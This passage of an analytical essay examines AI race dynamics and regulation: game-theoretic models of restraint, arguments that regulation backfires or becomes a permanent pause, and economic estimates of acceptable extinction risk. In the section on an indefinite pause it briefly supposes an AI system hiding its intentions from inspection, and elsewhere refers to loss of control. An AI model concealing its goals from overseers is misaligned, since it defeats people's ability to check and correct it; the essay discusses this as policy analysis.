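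Public alarm has grown since then. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic after millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had drawn wide attention to the subject.

The American government's position did not change with it. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Citizens' belief that C is higher affects the game only if it influences the people who decide.

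Rendall and colleagues also cite a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. Some people took a similar view in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red", meaning that they would rather risk nuclear war than lose. In the model, an official who really believed the slogan would have C at or below zero, and would race against an equal rival in all three settings in the table of thresholds.

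### Whether the prize is worth the danger

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to persuade such officials by accepting, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by advocates of an American race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

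The earliest danger in a race to superintelligence is war. A nuclear-armed state that was about to lose its ability to retaliate would have reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the rival finished its project. The United States could escape this threat only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know about the project, or expected to win. Rivals who did not understand superintelligence would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race. A project of that size would be hard to hide. And if the rivals expected to win, the race would be close, so the United States would not have the long lead it was supposed to use for safety work.

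Spying creates a similar difficulty. If rivals can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

A state that avoided war would then have to keep control of its own system. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely it is to lose control. They argue that a decisive advantage requires a very sudden jump in capability, because other states could match or interrupt a gradual advance. A sudden jump also leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Even if the methods worked, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country as well as its rivals, which might end democracy in a state that had raced to defend it.

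Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a trust game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This fits their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still work. But they chose the payoffs, and the conclusion depends on how much more a state gets from mutual restraint than from building alone.

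An advocate of racing could dispute that difference. If China held back, an American project would no longer be in a race, so it could take its time over safety and might seem worth more than mutual restraint. That would turn the trust game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman could still point to the danger of an attack and the concentration of power at home, but haste would no longer add to the risk of losing control.

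Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state that cares only about survival builds superintelligence. In their example, the United States believes that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. It builds because it considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, which is why they put so much weight on mutual confidence.

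In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. Writing with Rendall and others, they mention two reasons for doubt. Espionage might make any lead short-lived, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. A smaller prize for the winner means a lower W in the model of Roussel and colleagues. With equal states and σ = 0.1, a mutual pause is stable even for states with C = 0 if W is below about 0.39.

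Superintelligence that would let one state dominate the world would also be extremely dangerous to that state, while losing a race for anything weaker would matter less. But AI might fall between these cases, giving a large advantage in trade or intelligence gathering without allowing domination, and its developers might expect the danger to be moderate. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the dominant aim in American politics is a general technological lead over China, which need not involve a race to superintelligence. Their argument gives a government with only this aim little reason to accept strict rules on the AI it is building now.

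Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their case on several possible catastrophes besides loss of control, including misuse, a gradual loss of human influence, a preventive war, and a series of disruptions that together break down society. These rest on different assumptions, so a government that dismisses one still has to consider the others.

Rendall and colleagues accept that racing might be justified against an opponent that was certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible, partly because each side's conduct influences the other's. They add that China does not obviously behave as if it were racing to superintelligence, and that the United States has not done so consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. But China may feel compelled to race if American talk of a race takes hold. There is some evidence that China is already racing.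 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan for reaching superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment, which the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited in arguing against a moratorium. The plan belongs to a company, though, and doesn't show that the Chinese government shares the goal.

### Technologies that people have held back

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that restraint is more common than people in AI safety assume. She lists valuable technologies that societies have slowed or avoided for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued genetically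 modifying humans, even though it could make them more competitive and they never explicitly agreed to abstain.

Grace infers that economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people think. Her list is good evidence against the claim that nobody can hold back a profitable technology, but it is less relevant to rivalry between great powers, because few of these technologies would let one country dominate another. Nuclear weapons come closest to doing that, and several states built them. Grace includes nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons in her list, but acknowledges that they may just not be very useful.

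She also thinks coordination can require much less than a world treaty. For example, people everywhere avoid eating sand because hardly anyone wants to. If AI is dangerous enough that building it would be bad for the builder, accurate information might produce most of the restraint. Governments with similar interests could then pass similar laws without negotiating.

Grace uses a simple game to examine how dangerous AI must be for self-interest to lead to restraint. Two players each have 10 units. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10. But if either player builds, there is a chance that both lose everything.

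When the chance of doom is 50%, a player who builds alone can expect to lose 1 unit, and one who holds back alone loses 10. If both build, each can expect to lose 6, and if neither builds, neither loses anything. So each player wants to do what the other does. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if that chance is below 45%, and above 90% nobody has a reason to build.

Grace says that the median researcher in surveys puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5–10%, far below 45%. But the game treats extinction as no worse than having a rival take everything. If extinction were a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the game would stop being a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of about 8%, which is within the range of the researchers' estimates. Whether the players are in a trust game therefore depends as much on how bad they think extinction would be as on how likely they think it is.

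In another of her models, each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half the benefit of one side's safety work also reaches the other. Grace found a case in which one side does best by putting everything into safety, even though its opponent puts everything into speed and is then certain to win. The chance of doom from unaligned AI in this case is only 7%. By giving up the race, the careful side gets its opponent halfway to full safety, which is worth more to it than its own chance of winning.

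A state that holds back alone could still reduce the danger if its safety research were useful to its rival and the rival applied it. The argument for racing often assumes otherwise. Grace warns that her models probably aren't very good. She uses them to show that it isn't obvious whether a state should speed up or slow down, even when its opponent is racing.

### Whether danger produces its own response

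All these arguments depend on governments recognising the danger. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) expects that they will, and that regulation will become stricter as AI becomes more powerful. He thinks that capabilities will increase noticeably over years, which will let researchers demonstrate the dangers and the public become worried. He therefore rejects what he calls "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". Some earlier writers had imagined a small team building an AI in a basement, and its abilities then growing explosively within weeks or hours, so that society had no time to react.

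His evidence was the political activity of 2023, including the American executive order and the British summit, which came when AI had done relatively little harm. He thought it 60–90% likely that the United States would adopt safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Those requirements might include testing a model in a simulation or checking its answers with a separate lie detector.

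The deadline for that forecast is still years away. The loss of the executive order shows that a response can weaken while the technology advances, which is unexpected on Barnett's account of steadily stricter rules. He does not claim that regulation will be sufficient. He says governments might write poor rules, or making AI safe might be too hard for any normal amount of regulation. His example of a poor rule is a 1998 American copyright law that had strong bipartisan support and that, according to some critics, discouraged research on cryptography.

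Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has made a similar argument. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he sees "a self-modulating aspect" to the risk and has "a lot of faith in humanity rising up to meet that moment" (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025) dates the interview to 5 June 2025. The better-known phrase "humanity will rally" is a paraphrase, which appears in OODA Loop's *Behind the curtain what if they're right*.

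Pichai's own estimate of the underlying risk is unclear. The same commentary quotes him as conceding that it is "actually pretty high", but in the transcript he says "that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". His argument doesn't depend on his estimate, because he expects people to respond if the danger becomes serious.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, reply to him in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), an online supplement to their book. They think it is insane for the head of a company to race to build a technology that he believes endangers everyone, in the hope that humanity will deal with the danger. They also say that each group of decision-makers is relying on another. Policymakers in Washington often told them that the companies had their AI under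 control, while people in the industry said that regulation would fix the problem. In June 2025, an adviser they knew said that Congress generally did not believe companies that said they were working on superintelligence.

This evidence is anecdotal and predates the alarm of 2026, but it points to a weakness in the argument that danger will prompt a response. Humanity can respond only if particular people do something hard or unprofitable, such as passing a law or delaying a product, and anyone who is confident that others will do it has less reason to go first. Some of the people best placed to act began to respond when the heads of rival companies backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Rendall and colleagues cite a news report that President Trump played down such calls.

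## The view that strong regulation would do more harm than good

Some people who take the danger from AI seriously still don't want governments to regulate it heavily. They expect the rules governments would actually pass to leave people no safer, or less safe. If they are right, a government that declines to regulate has made a good decision, and there is no coordination failure to explain.

Most people who hold this view object to some measures and accept others. Barnett expects regulation to become stricter as AI improves. He is sympathetic to licences for deploying powerful systems and to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, but he opposes an indefinite pause.

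### A short pause that becomes permanent

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett estimates a 10–50% chance of something close to a lasting ban, meaning legal restrictions that hold back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end date.

He sees three ways this could happen. A government could ban the technology, as many have banned human cloning. It could keep extending a temporary halt. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany declared a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its plants. Or it could set requirements so strict that hardly anyone meets them. Building a nuclear plant is legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has been almost flat since 1990.

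Barnett thinks governments would extend an AI pause by default, because nobody could show that it was safe to end it. A system might hide its intentions even from close inspection, so companies that had to prove their systems safe might fail to do so for decades. Ending a long pause could also be dangerous, because developers could suddenly use all the computing power that had become available in the meantime, and AI might improve almost overnight. A government that foresaw this would have another reason to extend the pause.

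A long pause would delay the benefits of AI, and Barnett also worries that it would be hard to enforce. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Even if an international ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000%, a decade of progress could cancel the increase. Barnett concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. He would accept one if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he didn't think the evidence came close to showing that.

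The best reply is that if a pause can last only under a police state, governments will probably let the pause lapse rather than create one. A commenter on the essay argued that people and states would almost certainly resume AI development rather than accept totalitarianism. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. This makes tyranny a realistic danger, but it doesn't show that a pause would cause it.

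His historical cases are also mixed evidence. Moratoriums on recombinant DNA research (1974) and on experiments that make viruses more dangerous (2014) ended fairly quickly. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a lasting treaty, but few people would call that a mistake. Germany's decision to give up nuclear power is a better example of a government overshooting, though it didn't stop other countries from running reactors.

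A pause needs a condition for ending it. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate on pausing AI, reports that the organisers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter that asked for one. One objection was that everyone would be roughly where they had started six months later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) favours developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, under many of the assumptions he tries. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. People might decide that an early pause had been pointless and refuse another when they needed one, or the work might move into the military if national security were exempt. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, and the forum version of the paper warns that other factors matter too.

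### Bad rules and captured regulators

The economics writer Tabarrok (2024) argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that governments are badly placed to deal with catastrophic risk. Most of the harm would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so politicians gain little by preventing it. They gain more by protecting small, well-organised groups and keeping up with foreign armies.

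Tabarrok expects these incentives to distort even a successful safety campaign. He gives the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that came out of the environmental movement. He says it now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels because it exempts oil and gas projects but not solar or wind farms, and highways but not high-speed rail. He saw early signs of this distortion at a 2023 Senate hearing, where Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

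*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a forum essay, describes imagined examples of such distortions. In one, a safety researcher wants to investigate a new model's unexplored capabilities, but her manager makes her work on its trouble recognising faces with tattoos or piercings, because an outdated regulation requires it. In another, a regulator refuses a small group the computing power for a harmless safety experiment, while large AI and defence companies get approval. In a third, a licensing law shuts down freely available models, so everyone has to buy AI from a few corporations, which become more powerful than the government.

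Tabarrok fears that governments will concentrate power in their own hands. They could restrict private AI while continuing to develop AI for weapons, policing and propaganda. He compares this to nuclear technology, where governments cracked down on civilian use and raced to build bombs. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, added in the comments that governments might also be worse than companies at making AI systems do what people intend.

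Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned with the rules under discussion, gave the most useful reply. He agreed that regulation often goes wrong, and had thought the big companies would most likely capture it, so that the rules spared the developers who most needed restraint. But he thought having no rules was more dangerous, and compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it.

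He therefore wanted narrow rules that would be harder to misuse. Companies would have to tell the public what their internal systems could do, so that nobody could run a secret project. They would also have to publish their reasons for believing that a system had the goals and limits they intended, so that outsiders could criticise that reasoning. Kokotajlo thought a general pause was also harder to capture than a complicated set of rules. But Barnett fears that a general pause would never end, so choosing one to reduce the risk of capture may increase the risk of a permanent pause.

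Another commenter pointed out that companies also have short horizons. Tabarrok replied that owners care about the future because it affects what their property will sell for. A farmer about to retire still looks after the soil, since exhausted land sells for less. This argument applies to damage to the owner's property, but not to harm to strangers or to a disaster that leaves no buyers. Tabarrok himself says that companies' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways.

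The commenter Wei Dai, whose parents had lived under totalitarianism, thought that advanced AI would itself make the concentration of power more likely. He supported a pause partly to allow time to prevent this. Which policy is safer depends on whether a regulator or an unregulated company could more easily seize control. Tabarrok relies mostly on analogy and the other essay mostly on invented scenes, so they show how regulation could fail but not how often it would.

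### Rules that bind only the careful

In another scenario from *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the United States shuts down its AI companies out of fear. Some researchers move to India and Australia, and work continues in China and elsewhere. Within one to four years AI is as advanced as before, but the countries building it now care less about safety. Most safety research done in America in the meantime turns out to be useless, because the systems researchers could still study there were too weak.

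Some invented numbers show when this could happen. Suppose a careful developer has a 70% chance of building the first powerful system and a reckless rival has a 30% chance. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if the careful developer is first and 20% if the rival is, so the total risk is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%.

A rule now binds only the careful developer. It cuts that developer's risk to 2%, but slows it so much that its chance of winning falls to 50%, which raises the total risk to 11%. With these numbers, the rule reduces the total risk only if the careful developer still wins more than about 58% of the time.

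The result is different if the "careful" developer was not very careful before the rule. Suppose the rule cuts its chance of causing a catastrophe from 15% to 5%. The total risk then falls from 16.5% to 12.5%, even though the developer's chance of winning drops as much as before. So the argument is strongest against burdensome rules on developers who are already much safer than their rivals, and it weakens as the rule gets lighter or the safety gap gets smaller.

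The argument also assumes that the rival's behaviour is fixed. Participants in the race experiment tended to copy each other, and Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of the same race in which players imitate successful strategies. When imitation was fairly strong and the maximum risk was 90%, the best strategy was to start safe and then copy the opponent. At 60% it was better to start unsafe and then copy, and at 10% to be unsafe throughout. One side's restraint might therefore encourage the other's if both face a high risk and can see what the other is doing.

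People whose only objection to a rule is that rivals would escape it have a reason to seek a wider rule, because one that binds everyone avoids that problem.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Even a rule that reaches the companies it targets can reduce safety if companies divide the work of developing an AI system. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can invest in the system's performance and its safety. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them.

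The simplest version leaves out performance. The developer brings the system to safety level a, and the specialist then raises it to b. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals b. If the two companies split it evenly and costs rise with the square of the effort, they earn

developer: b/2 − a²

specialist: b/2 − (b − a)²

Without regulation, each party adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brought in. Each stops at 0.25, so the product's safety level reaches 0.5.

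Now suppose the law requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.4, less than the 0.5 the two companies were already achieving. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will have to reach 0.4 anyway, and the product's safety falls to 0.4. The developer's earnings rise slightly, from about 0.19 to 0.20. The specialist's fall to 0.04, but that is still better than leaving the market.

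| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 0.4 on the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Floor of 0.6 on the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the companies split the revenue evenly, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist backfires. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor will backfire for any split in which neither company takes all the revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer takes a larger share.

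In the last row, both companies earn more than they would without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. They could not reach this result by promising each other to invest more. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would do best to stop at 0.75, which would earn it about 0.31 instead of 0.25. That would leave the developer with 0.125, less than it earns with no promise, so it would not invest in the first place. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the law solves it by making both promises binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

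They found the same pattern when they added performance to the model and solved almost 50,000 variants by computer. Floors just below the unregulated level backfired when they fell mainly on the specialist, while those that fell about equally on both companies could benefit both.

The model is a limited argument against regulation. A floor at or above the level that companies would have chosen anyway can't backfire, so the remedy is a stronger or better-placed rule. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, companies in the simple version would provide none, and no floor could make the product less safe. Askell and colleagues doubt whether customers can recognise safe AI. If they are right, this kind of backfiring is less likely, but companies are also less likely to welcome strict rules, since part of the gain in the last row comes from customers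 paying for a safer product.

### When a race is better without a rule

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when regulation would help companies in a race. Teams in the model can either work safely or skip precautions and work s times as fast. A team that skips them throughout loses everything with probability p. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

Consider a short race, in which the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two unsafe teams reach the prize s times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. They would both do better by being safe if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

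p > 1 − 1/s

But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Because of this temptation, safety spreads without regulation only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams take precautions anyway, so regulation changes nothing. Between 33% and 78%, teams skip precautions even though they would all prefer everyone to take them, so regulation helps. Below 33%, regulation makes teams worse off. At a 20% risk, for example, teams that skip precautions earn 1.2 for every 1 they would earn if they all took them, so requiring precautions would reduce their income by a sixth.

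The range in which regulation helps widens with more teams, because a race is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins. In a long race, where teams' income comes mainly from each round, the opposite problem can arise. Teams may stay safe even when the risk is so low that they would all earn more by being unsafe, and a regulator could increase their income by monitoring them less.

But "welfare" in this model means the average earnings of the teams. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a setback hurts the other teams, and the results for short races held, but that version also left out harm to anyone outside the race. If each team's setback also did outsiders ten times as much harm as a safe team earns, safety at s = 1.5 would be better for society whenever the risk was above about 4%, instead of 33%. The model is therefore useful for ordinary commercial failures, but could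 badly underestimate the value of preventing a catastrophe. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that most models of AI races assume that the winner takes everything and leave out users, institutions and social pressure.

### When failing to regulate would be a mistake

Failing to adopt a rule is a mistake only if the rule removes more danger than it creates, and the difference is worth the rule's cost. In the earlier example of countries A and B, a joint rule cut each country's risk of losing 100 from 10% to 2% and cost each country 3. Suppose that a badly written rule cut the risk only to 6%, and that the new powers it gave to governments added a 2% risk of an equally large loss. The rule would then reduce each country's expected loss by 2 but still cost 3, so both would be right to refuse it even if they trusted each other completely.

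The view that strong regulation would do more harm than good differs from the claim that coordination is impossible. People who make that claim think strong regulation would be worth having, and that countries or companies would adopt it if they could rely on one another. Someone who would still oppose a rule that everyone was certain to obey is objecting to the rule itself.

Barnett's and Tabarrok's main objections would still apply to a rule that everyone obeyed, because it could last too long or serve the wrong people. In fact, a permanent worldwide pause is a danger only if governments can coordinate much better than the competition view implies. The fear that reckless rivals will take the lead would not apply to a rule that everyone obeyed. If a rule is harmful when only some adopt it but good when everyone does, the failure to adopt it together is a coordination failure.

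## What regulation would cost if AI is dangerous and if it is not

A rule meant to prevent an AI catastrophe costs something whether or not the catastrophe would have happened without it. Nobody can know beforehand whether it would have, so a government has to consider what the rule would cost and achieve in several possible futures. The first three rows of the table below differ in how dangerous AI turns out to be. The last row describes a rule that goes wrong, which could happen however dangerous AI is.

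| | Light rules, such as testing and reporting | Temporary pause | Lasting ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI would have gone well anyway** | Companies pay for tests nobody needed | The benefits arrive late, and some people die waiting for them | The world loses the benefits |
| **Catastrophe unless governments adopt the rule** | The rule saves everyone for very little | The rule saves everyone at the price of a delay | The rule saves everyone, but they go without the benefits |
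| **Catastrophe even with the rule** | Companies pay, and good test results may reassure people wrongly | The catastrophe comes later, so people gain some years | Somebody breaks the ban, and until then people have gone without the benefits |
| **The rule blocks the benefits for good** | Only if requirements pile up until hardly anyone can meet them | The pause never ends | Certain, unless a later government repeals the ban |

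Light rules do little damage in most of these futures, but they may also do little good. For example, a test that reveals a danger won't prevent a catastrophe if nobody has the power to stop the AI's release. A ban could remove much more of the danger, but it does the most damage if AI is not dangerous.

### A test for adopting a rule

A rule is worth adopting when

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of catastrophe without the rule, r is the share of that risk the rule removes, L is the loss from a catastrophe, and C is the rule's expected cost. If a catastrophe would probably happen despite the rule, r is small. C includes the value of AI's benefits multiplied by the chance that the rule permanently blocks them.

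With invented numbers, let L be 100:

| | Share of risk removed | Cost | Net gain if p = 5% | Net gain if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 20% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Pause | 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Ban | 90% | 20 | −15.5 | −2 |

At a 5% risk, the pause passes the test, since 2.5 is more than 2, but light rules do better. A government therefore has to compare the measures with each other as well as with doing nothing. At a 20% risk, the pause is the best of the three. If the pause had a one-in-ten chance of turning into a ban, its expected cost would rise to 3.8, so it would fail the test at a 5% risk but still be the best choice at 20%.

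The ban fails in both columns only because the example values the benefits of AI at a fifth of the loss from a catastrophe. If they were worth a tenth, the ban would pass at 20%. The result therefore depends heavily on how the benefits of AI compare with survival, which several economists have tried to work out.

### Growth against extinction

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for all of humanity between building transformative AI and never building it. Transformative AI means AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without it, as it has in the past, and by between 5% and 40% a year with it. They think 20–30% is likely, because computing power has grown at about that rate.

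They expect growth this fast only if AI also takes over the important decisions, since slow human decisions would hold the economy back. Handing over those decisions also creates the danger, because people then can't correct the AI if its goals turn out to be wrong.

The planner values consumption C at

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where θ is risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. At θ = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of C. Extinction reduces utility to zero for good. Suppose that extinction either happens as soon as AI takes over or never happens. If W₀ is the total value of the future without AI and W₁ is its value if AI goes well, the planner is indifferent when the risk is

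p = 1 − W₀/W₁

This is the break-even risk. With a discount rate of 3%, meaning that the planner gives each year about 3% less weight than the year before, the results are as follows:

| Growth with AI | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 30% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.00115% |
| 40% | 53% | 0.30% | 0.0012% |

(One passage of the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, which is a misprint.)

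The columns differ so much because utility has a ceiling when θ is above 1. At θ = 1 each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are, so very fast growth can make up for a large risk. At θ = 2 utility is 1 − 1/C, which never reaches 1. Someone with a consumption of 100 already has a utility of 0.99. Unlimited wealth would add 0.01 and death would take away 0.99, so no amount of wealth could justify a risk of death of more than 1%.

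Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support. They warn that θ in their model measures both how evenly people like to spread consumption over time and how much risk of extinction humanity should accept, and that these may have little to do with each other.

They also consider an extinction that is certain but comes later. At 30% growth, a planner with θ = 1 would accept it if it came at least 42 years after AI took over. With θ = 1.5, the planner would accept it only if it came at least 196 years after.

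All these figures compare AI with never having it, so they apply to a lasting ban. A pause gives up much less. With θ = 1, 30% growth and a 10% risk of extinction, the same formulas imply that waiting a year before building AI is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to below about 8.9%. With θ = 1.5, a year's wait is worthwhile even if the risk stays at 10%, because the lost growth hardly matters and everyone is sure of another year before facing the risk.

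In the model, a ban on AI also costs as much as a rule that keeps people in charge of it. Growiec and Prettner set growth at 1.75% whenever AI has not taken over, though they expect AI under human control to speed up growth somewhat. A rule that allowed this kind of AI would therefore cost less than the model implies.

### What a life is worth

Stanford economist Charles Jones studied the same trade-off in 2024. In one of his examples, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. The Digital Speaker's *AI*, a short summary of his work, reports that people might accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe in return for incomes 50 times as high.

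A simple calculation gives the same answer. Suppose utility is logarithmic and a year of life is now worth six years' consumption, so utility starts at 6. Each further year of AI adds 0.1 to utility but carries a 1% risk of losing all of it. The planner would continue until utility reaches 10, when the gain equals the expected loss. That takes 40 years, with a total risk of 33%. With θ = 2 and the same starting value, the planner would stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

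Jones doesn't think even faster growth would change much. Stanford GSB's *What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024) quotes him saying that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity", the imagined moment when growth becomes infinite. But he found that people could reasonably accept much larger risks if AI also helped them live longer. Extra years of life may hold their value better than extra wealth, which quickly loses value for someone who is already rich.

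Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the value of $10 million per life that American government agencies use when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head of about $85,000. He also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of its output to fight Covid-19, which had a mortality of about 0.3%.

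In his model, the share of output worth spending, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where δ is the risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

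His main example is less cautious. He assumes that spending could lower a 1% risk to 0.5% at best, and that spending a whole year's output would lower it to 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Because nobody knows how large the risk is or how much of it spending could remove, Jones ran 10 million simulations in which the risk varied between 0% and 2% and the share that could be removed varied from none to all. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of output. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In the main example, any spending would be a waste if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. Jones counted only people alive today in these simulations. Adding some concern for future generations raised the average to 18.4%.

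In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the right amount to spend on reducing AI risk was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even his lower figure, 1% of American output, would be more than $310 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. Spending has surely grown since, but $310 billion is several thousand times the 2020 amount.

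Jones's model applies to regulation if a rule that costs 1% of output lowers the risk as much as spending 1% of output on research. Using his value of life would also change Growiec and Prettner's results a lot. If the life of someone with 40 years left is worth 180 years' consumption, each of those years is worth about 4.5 years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner's published figures correspond to a starting consumption of about 47,000, probably in dollars a year, and utility that reaches zero when consumption falls to 1. With these values, a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption at θ = 1, 430 at θ = 1.5 and 47,000 at θ = 2.

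Setting a year of life at 4.5 years' consumption in their formula, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, gives very different break-even risks:

| | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 45% | 0.28% | 0.00115% |
| With a year of life worth 4.5 years' consumption | 65% | 20% | 10% |

So a planner refuses nearly all risk only if it is risk-averse and also values life far more highly than governments do. The second row is much closer to the risks experts discuss. The median AI researcher puts the risk at 5–10% in surveys, and at that level a planner using American values of life might well go ahead, or at least find the choice close.

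There is good reason to value humanity's survival more highly than these values suggest. Agencies base them on small risks to individuals. When individuals die, others live on and have children, but after an extinction nobody would be left to do so. Growiec and Prettner argue that people may reasonably fear a risk of extinction more than an equal risk to their own lives. How much more is a moral question outside the scope of both models.

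### Deaths during a delay

In Growiec and Prettner's model, humanity survives forever if it doesn't build AI, but everyone alive today will still die. Bostrom counts about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of them. Anyone deciding whether to delay it therefore has to weigh the deaths that would occur in the meantime.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine keeps everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence brings a risk x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

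(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's 97% is far higher than Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% because they value AI's benefits and the loss from extinction differently. Growiec and Prettner treat the benefit as wealth, which soon adds little as people get richer, and extinction as the loss of an endless future. Bostrom treats the benefit as a much longer life, and extinction as the loss of only the 40 years each living person had left. He doesn't count people who haven't been born.

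A government could also wait while researchers make AI safer, and Bostrom calculates how long it should. Roughly speaking, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk of catastrophe falls each year by more than a person's chance of dying that year, multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. Someone expected to live another 40 years has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, the chance of success is 80%, and multiplying the two chances gives 2%. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, it also falls by about two percentage points in the first year. The best delay is therefore only eight months, after which people launch at a risk of nearly 19%.

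These are his optimal delays when safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year:
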